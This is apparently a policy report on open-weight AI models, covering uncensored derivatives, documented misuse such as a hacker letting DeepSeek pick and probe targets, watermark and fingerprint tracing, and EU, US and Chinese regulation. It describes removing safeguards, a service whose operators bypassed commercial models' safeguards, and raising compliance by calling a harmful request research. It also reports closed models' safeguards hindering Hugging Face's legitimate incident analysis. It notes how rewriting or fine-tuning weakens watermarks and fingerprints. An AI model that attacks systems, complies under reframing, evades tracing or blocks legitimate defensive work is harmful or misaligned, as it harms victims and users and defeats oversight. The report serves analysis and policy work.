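The totals are uncertain because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand. 10a Labs cites two earlier studies that got different numbers: Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 by training a program on a small set of known examples. The three studies searched in different ways, so their differing totals don't show a trend.

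Three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies. 10a Labs argues that removing an original does little to reduce its availability, because the copies stay online under other accounts. That is probably true of popular models, but the evidence is mixed. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says these copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many it could still find. A platform could also reduce the supply considerably by acting against the few accounts that make half the copies, at least until others took over.

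In the same data, models of Chinese origin rose from 1 percent of new uncensored releases in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 80 percent of the Chinese-origin total, while Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western total. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide availability of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models among people who remove safeguards. That explanation fits the January 2026 sample of Hugging Face's 500 most-downloaded models, in which Qwen accounted for nearly a fifth. Both sources count models rather than users, so neither shows which country's models people use most.

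10a Labs then searched GitHub for applications and found 1,643 projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 percent processed documents. 10a Labs had used GPT-5 to classify the models, and it used a similar process to rate the applications. It rated 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It rated none as harmless, which seems too severe for software that processes documents.

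The number of malicious applications also doesn't show how many attacks people have carried out with them. GitHub users bookmark projects they like by giving them stars. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

Ease of installation seems to affect use more than the number of models does. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the surge in uncensored models, at about the time that Ollama, a program that can install a model with a single command, became well established. Of the projects, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

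### Confirmed misuse

One of the best-documented attacks with an open-weight model didn't require anyone to download the weights. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected DeepSeek to attack tools and let it choose targets. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model searched for exposed systems, found public attack code, and abandoned one product when its attempts failed. It then chose another product with more than 25,000 exposed installations in China, checked about 40, and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of the three because their settings blocked the attack.

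The hacker had more success with conventional methods. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker had manually stolen data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers. Still, the AI did in minutes what Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours.

The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented this, though stronger safeguards might have. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its policies and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 learned about the operation only because the AI agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the hacker's files. A more careful attacker with a private copy of the model would have left much less to find.

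Incident databases can distort such cases. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that says the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft. Unit 42 attributes the theft to the hacker's manual work. Anyone who counted incidents from such summaries would record a successful autonomous attack that didn't happen.

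Evidence about state-backed hackers is broader but less precise. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers could not always identify which model the hackers had used. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but more staff or new orders might have too. DeepSeek's models are also available through an API, so a hacker's use of one doesn't show that open weights made a difference.

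For extremism, *Guardrails Under Test* cites Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker, which lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools, but the published total doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones. A link to a death doesn't establish that the attacker needed AI. The tracker probably misses recent cases, because arrests and prosecutions can come months or years after the conduct.

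Fraud is especially hard to trace to a particular model. A scam email seldom contains any sign of which model wrote it, so investigators usually need the fraudster's computer or account records.

These cases confirm that attackers use open-weight models, but none of them is a major attack that required a downloaded model.

### Why the record favours closed models

Investigators often catch misuse of closed models because the provider can see it, so comparing the number of known incidents for closed and open-weight models is misleading. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with a closed model and 100 with private copies of an open-weight one. The closed model's provider detects 40. Outside investigators discover a tenth of the other 160 attacks and can identify the model in half of those they discover, for both types of model. The known incidents would then number 43 for the closed model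 and 5 for the open-weight one, even though attackers used both equally.

| | Closed model | Private copies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Detected by the provider | 40 | 0 |
| Discovered later by investigators | 6 | 10 |
| Model identified by investigators | 3 | 5 |
| Attacks on record with a known model | 43 | 5 |

*Invented numbers.*

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on what Google learns from its own Gemini models, describes attackers moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. Developers cannot collect similar data from private copies of their models. Records of misuse could therefore contain many more attacks with a closed model than with an open one, even if attackers used both equally.

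Researchers also read criminal forums, but what people discuss there is a biased measure of what they use. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 6.5 times as often as any other model. This suggests that many criminals prefer a familiar service that needs no hardware. However, Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, says that in the first half of 2026 criminals had ready-made tools to run on their own machines and no longer needed developers on public forums. If so, forum discussion of open-weight models could fall while their use rises. Transmit Security and Flashpoint both profit from concern about cybercrime, and neither claim gives the number of attacks.

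Criminals' claims about their tools are also unreliable. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold on illicit marketplaces as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. A researcher who believed the advertisement would have misclassified the service.

### Forecasts and laboratory results

Much of the concern about open weights is about what attackers could do next. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) uses current evidence to make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, and describes two hypothetical scenarios. These predictions are not evidence that such attacks have occurred. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research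 (UNIDIR), examines the growing risk from armed groups, criminals and other non-state actors, and why policy has not kept pace. The risk these groups pose is also a separate question from how often they have already used open models.

Some sources combine an incident with a forecast. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving Claude only vague instructions and letting it work out the rest. It says the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. The forecast is plausible given how quickly open-weight models have improved, but the documented attack is evidence about closed models.

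In a laboratory test, Tech Against Terrorism gave harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two models without safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Changing only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance across all the models from 17 to 42 percent. The test measured how often the models complied, but not how many terrorists have made such requests.

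There is some evidence that real attackers get less out of AI than laboratory tests suggest. A security specialist told Axios in June 2026 that much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks wasn't very good, because few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale. This is weak reassurance now, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since been released and take less skill to use.

### Evidence of benefit

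A claimed benefit should meet the same standard as a claimed harm. It should have a known user and a result, with some reason to think a closed model would not have done as well.

Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach comes close to this standard. *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* (SC Media) dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July 2026, though other coverage puts it a few days later. An autonomous AI system got into some internal datasets and obtained credentials for some of the company's services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the attackers as OpenAI's models and describes a 23-page report that Hugging Face published later that month.

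Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system. Its security team then wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but the safeguards on American closed models hindered this work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The Stack quotes the company's complaint that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending sensitive logs to another company.

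This is good evidence that open weights helped, but it doesn't show by how much. Analysts could have gone through the records more slowly without a language model, or the company could have asked a closed developer to lift the restrictions. Hugging Face also has an interest in publicising the case, because its business depends on open models.

**Research** offers more systematic evidence. Che and colleagues and TamperBench ran tampering tests that an ordinary API would not have allowed. Some of this research concerns dangers that open weights themselves create, so not all of it is a net gain, but the results can also help developers of closed models.

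**Local-language use** is less certain. People have built speech models for Central Kurdish from open weights, so adaptation to a neglected language is possible. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to move toward English. Of the models that listed any language, more than 75 percent listed English and 4.4 percent listed Chinese, the second most common. Listing fewer languages isn't necessarily a loss, because a model for Kurdish nurses may need only Kurdish. Still, the figures don't support the idea that most adaptation serves neglected languages. Researchers would have to study the people who use models adapted to those languages to find out whether the models help anyone.

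Private use of open models is hard to measure because, like private misuse, it leaves little public evidence. This is true, for example, of a hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep its patients' records there. *Guardrails Under Test* says that organisations choose open models for cost, privacy, legal compliance and control, but these are reasons for adopting a model, not measured results. Surveys could help, since a hospital has little reason to hide that it uses an open model.

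**Cost savings** are easier to estimate from prices than to confirm. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but a company saves less than half if the cheaper model uses more tokens or makes mistakes that staff have to correct. A company that runs the model itself must also pay for chips and engineers. Comparing the full cost of completing the same work before and after a company switched would give better evidence.

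### Tracing text and derivatives

Investigators could attribute more incidents if they could tell which model had produced a text, or which model another had come from. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In one common method for text, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half, then makes the green ones slightly more probable. Readers shouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Since about half the tokens in ordinary text would be green by chance, the detector calculates:

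z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and z measures how far the result is above chance, in standard deviations. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 100 million times. If 14 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and unmarked text would score at least this high about 6 percent of the time. The method is therefore much more reliable for an essay than for a text message.

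Rewriting also weakens the pattern. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to about 120, and z falls to 2.8. A website that used 2.8 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written texts of that length.

The program that favours green tokens is separate from an open-weight model's weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. A developer can instead put the watermark in the weights by training the model to favour those tokens, but further fine-tuning can weaken or remove it. A watermark will therefore mostly identify text from people who weren't trying to hide its origin.

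A fingerprint helps identify the model itself. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and later sends that prompt to a service that may be running a derivative. If the service gives the unusual answer, it is probably using the developer's model. A normal answer proves little, because fine-tuning or merging may have removed the fingerprint, or the service may filter strange requests. Once the prompt becomes public, anyone can train the model to stop giving the unusual answer.

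Provenance tests check whether two models are related by looking for similarities that nobody added on purpose. A researcher who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, whereas models trained from different random starting points have very different weights, so close similarity can be strong evidence that the models are related. However, someone who wants to hide the relationship can rearrange or retrain the weights.

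If the suspected derivative is available only through an API, the researcher can give both models the same prompts and check whether they choose the same next words unusually often. This is weaker evidence because a model trained on another model's answers can learn to imitate it. For example, Inkling was trained partly on text generated by Kimi K2.5, so the two might respond alike even though they don't share weights.

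Comparing weights could supply many of the missing connections between models in Hugging Face's family trees, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* suggests examining the weights in future work. This would help platforms find unlabelled copies of a model with a known flaw, but it would not show who had downloaded the copies or how they were using them.

### Gaps in monitoring

Monitoring is immature even where developers can see what users do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; also known as AI 800-4) describes the gaps and barriers in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The open questions listed in CAISI's summary of the report include how often to monitor a system, whether to monitor riskier uses more closely, how to combine automated checks with human ones, and how monitoring should relate to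 auditing.

The first step in monitoring an open-weight model is to decide who should do it. An inference provider can watch for abuse in the requests it handles, and a hospital can check whether the model's summaries lead to mistakes. Neither can see the other's data, and the developer may not see any of it. The provider and the hospital could share totals and descriptions of serious incidents without sharing anyone's prompts, but someone running the model privately to cause harm will not take part.

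The data on derivatives suggest a partial answer to how often to measure use and misuse. Developers could repeat their checks when the number of derivatives jumps, or when a compressed version becomes available through a program such as Ollama, rather than checking once on a fixed date.

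## Legal duties of developers and hosts

Developers of open-weight models have mostly decided for themselves how much to test, document and monitor. In the European Union, the law has required some of this work since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect it since 2 August 2026. The United States has relied on export controls and voluntary reviews. China regulates public AI services more tightly than the publication of model weights.

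### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) counts uploading weights to a public repository as putting them on the market, even if downloads are free. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload may not count. The rules cover providers anywhere in the world. When Moonshot AI uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is Moonshot, not Hugging Face.

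A model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

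The duties depend on whether the model qualifies for an open-source exemption and whether it falls into the "systemic risk" category, which is for the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
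| An EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Providers have to keep the documentation up to date after release. Those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

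The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models are already transparent. It kept the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory because weights reveal little about training data. But weights don't reveal how much energy a developer used either, and the exemption lets developers skip the technical documentation that would record this social effect, which they now seldom report.

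### Which licences qualify

To get the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence requires such permission, so Meta can't claim the exemption for that model.

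Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory limits on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. GLM-5.3's licence is harder to classify because Z.AI could defend its security review for very large companies as a safety measure, but basing the condition on revenue makes it look more like a commercial restriction.

A developer can sell optional services, such as a paid API, without losing the exemption. It can also verify who downloads the model. But the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. A developer that used email addresses from a gated download for marketing would therefore lose the exemption.

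### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so by the estimate above its training would reach this threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Some developers of open-weight models were training on more text than that in 2025, so the presumption probably applies to K3.1 Pro.

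The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category, which is sensible for open weights. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is as capable or has as much impact as the most advanced ones.

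Some of the extra duties suit closed models better than open ones. Protecting weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them, a developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and a recall ordered by the Commission would not reach private copies. The most useful duties for an open-weight model are to evaluate it and reduce its risks before release.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must explain how it meets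 them and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may reduce a fine for a developer that has carried out the Code's commitments.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

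A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties.

The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold in 2025. It chose a relative measure because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a larger model. Compute is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned, but it poorly reflects how dangerous the model has become, since removing a model's refusals of harmful requests takes very little compute.

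### An example: a fine-tuned legal model

A German software company downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, fine-tunes it on two billion tokens of court decisions, and uploads the result to Hugging Face under its own name. It also sells law firms a chatbot built on the fine-tuned model.

The fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the earlier formula. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't estimate that model's training compute, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,700 times what the company used. The company would have to train on more than five trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

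| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Provider of the original model | All those for a model with systemic risk |
| German company, for the upload | Modifier below the threshold | None as a model provider |
| German company, for the chatbot | Provider of an AI system | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and mark generated text so that software can recognise it |
| Hugging Face | Host | Handle reports of illegal content |

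*This assumes that Moonshot has not excluded the EU market.*

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the marking rule has applied since August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The German company can add the marking to its chatbot but can't make people who download its weights do the same.

If the company also removes the model's refusals, it is unclear whether it has provider duties. The computation still falls far below the threshold, which suggests that it has none, but the threshold is only an indication, and the Commission's underlying test includes whether the change significantly affects systemic risk. The *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed the threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

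If Moonshot has clearly excluded the EU, the Commission would treat the German company as the model's provider once it sold its chatbot there. The guidelines set out this rule for products that contain a model, but it is less clear who is responsible if the company only uploads the weights. Responsibility is also unclear in a chain of derivatives. Ten modifiers could each use less than one-third of the original model's compute and together produce a very different model, without any of them becoming its provider.

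Hugging Face has separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. It generally isn't liable for illegal material that users upload unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. A host clearly must remove a model made from child abuse images, but it is less clear whether it must remove a lawful-looking model because the developer never published a training summary. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think platforms might face legal risk when their users don't comply.

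If the chatbot's bad advice damages someone's property, the German company may be liable under a separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product can be held liable as its manufacturer, but courts will have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a court might treat the company's free upload differently from its paid chatbot.

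### Enforcement in the EU so far

The Commission acts through its AI Office. Its powers include demanding documents, getting access to models for testing, requiring corrective measures, and imposing fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. It says the copyright and transparency questions were aimed especially at developers that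 had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary. Developers of open-weight models could easily receive these questions, since even exempt ones must publish a training summary.

The best-known safety inquiry concerns closed models. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies sell access in the EU and can change their models quickly. The Commission would find it much harder to enforce the rules against a foreign developer that has no European revenue and whose models have been downloaded millions of times.

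### The AI Act on Hugging Face

In November 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues published the first systematic count of how often people mention the AI Act on Hugging Face. They searched the platform's public records for the Act's name and number, and two people classified every match by hand, agreeing 96 percent of the time.

| Record | Number searched | Relevant mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
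| Cards for models, datasets and Spaces | Over 4.2 million | 1,394 | 0.033% |
| Discussions | About 1 million | 41 | 0.004% |
| Descriptions of changes to files | About 73 million | 132 | 0.0002% |

Of the 1,394 cards, 1,012 belonged to models, and 94 percent of those contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some uploaders said they complied, while others passed the responsibility to users. They seldom explained how anyone had complied. Nine of the 1,394 cards claimed that the Act did not apply, and one of these wrongly described the Commission's 10²³ FLOP guideline as a threshold in the Act itself.

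Fifteen of the 41 discussions alleged that someone had broken the Act. One user started ten of these, and other people reported that user for spam in three. Users therefore do very little to enforce the Act. Some evidence suggests that the Act has changed which models are available, since the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it retired them partly in anticipation of the new requirements.

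The low numbers don't show that most developers are breaking the law. Most models on Hugging Face are probably too small to count as general-purpose or are derivatives made with little computation, so their uploaders have no provider duties. Others may comply without mentioning the Act in a card, or may mention it in cards the study excluded because they weren't in English. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some uploaders wrongly assume the open-source exemption covers anything on the platform. They recommend that Hugging Face automatically check which models need documentation and offer templates. This would help small developers most, because they are the least likely to have a lawyer.

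### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models.

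By August 2026 the administration had a voluntary process for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. The rules were still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the process a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

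Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the argument that reviewing open models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards, noting that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. It also argues that a mandatory review needs the threat of a ban, and quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Peng is probably right about weights that are already public, but a review before publication could still stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model. Exempting open-weight models from review does less harm while American ones are well behind the best closed models, as Amazon Ergo was in December.

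The administration's position may be changing. Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models as they caught up with closed ones. Some of the concern is commercial. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is giving weights away to sell the services around them and make other countries dependent. A licensing law would face a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

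State law applies to some developers of open-weight models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It treats letting other people copy or modify a model as deployment, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, and afterwards report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

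California's computation threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would need to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. The law probably covers few open-weight models today. Computation used for later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, and a developer must also report on any substantially modified version of a covered model. It is unclear how these rules apply to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

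### What export controls can still reach

In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control excluded any weights that their developer had "published". The department never enforced it, and its Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the regulations containing it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

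The US Commerce Department has used export powers against a closed developer. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. The legal difficulty is that the weights stay on American servers and only access to the model crosses a border, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

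The same order would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights, because the company could not have switched off access to them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026, Lawfare) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, but only if they target the right chokepoints, which no longer include the weights themselves.

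Chips are a better candidate for export controls. The November rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Its main purpose is to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models, so it applies before any weights exist. Controls on chips can also make a published model harder to run, especially one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. They have much less effect on the use of small models, or on people who already have chips.

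The government can also restrict the developer. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which limits what American suppliers may export to them. Listing a company could slow only its future models.

Just Security opposes export controls on open models because they would be porous and might damage innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. The objection is strong for public weights but weaker for chips, which a government can count and stop at a border. A government that wants to control a dangerous model's weights has to act before they are published, and the American government usually can't do that for a Chinese model.

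### China

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover companies that offer services to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that builds such a service on someone else's model has duties of its own. The rules apply less clearly to a developer that publishes weights for others to download, because it may not be offering a service.

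The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and carries no penalties of its own. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends that developers of open-source models work more closely with the communities that share and modify them to strengthen risk disclosure rules, define prohibited uses clearly, and settle who has which security obligations. This gives modifiers and hosting communities some of the responsibility, whereas the EU's compute threshold exempts most modifiers from the duties of model providers. However, the recommendation doesn't decide who is liable when a modified model causes harm.

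Uren reported in July that China was apparently also considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, the government could block a model before its release, and people outside China might not get the next version of a model they already use.
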